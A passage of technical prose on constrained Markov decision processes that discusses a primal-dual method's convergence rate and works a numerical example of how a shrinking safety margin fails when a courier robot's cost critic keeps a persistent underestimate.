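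*Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) also allows a neural network to produce the action probabilities. With a margin, the method achieves zero violation while the gap between its reward and the best possible reward shrinks as T^(−1/3), where T is the number of updates. Halving that gap takes eight times as many updates. The paper avoids the approximation error by assuming that the network can come arbitrarily close to any policy's pattern of visits to states and actions. A large network might do so in a small problem, but a designer can't easily check this for a robot.

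Shrinking the margin to zero is risky if the critic's error doesn't also shrink to zero. Suppose a critic underestimates the courier's cost by 3 + 20/√t after t episodes, and the margin is 40/√t. The margin covers the underestimate for the first 44 episodes. By episode 400, the underestimate is 4 and the margin is 2, so a policy that uses its whole estimated budget exceeds the limit by 2. By episode 10,000, the excess is 2.8. The added cost in MICE also fades, so it carries a similar risk.

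The designers can instead regularly compare predicted costs with those of fresh episodes and shrink the margin towards the error they still measure. In this example, a margin of 3 + 20/√t would be enough. It would never fall below 3, and since each unit of margin reduces the courier's reward by 0.2, the courier would lose at least 0.6 units of reward per delivery until someone improved the critic.
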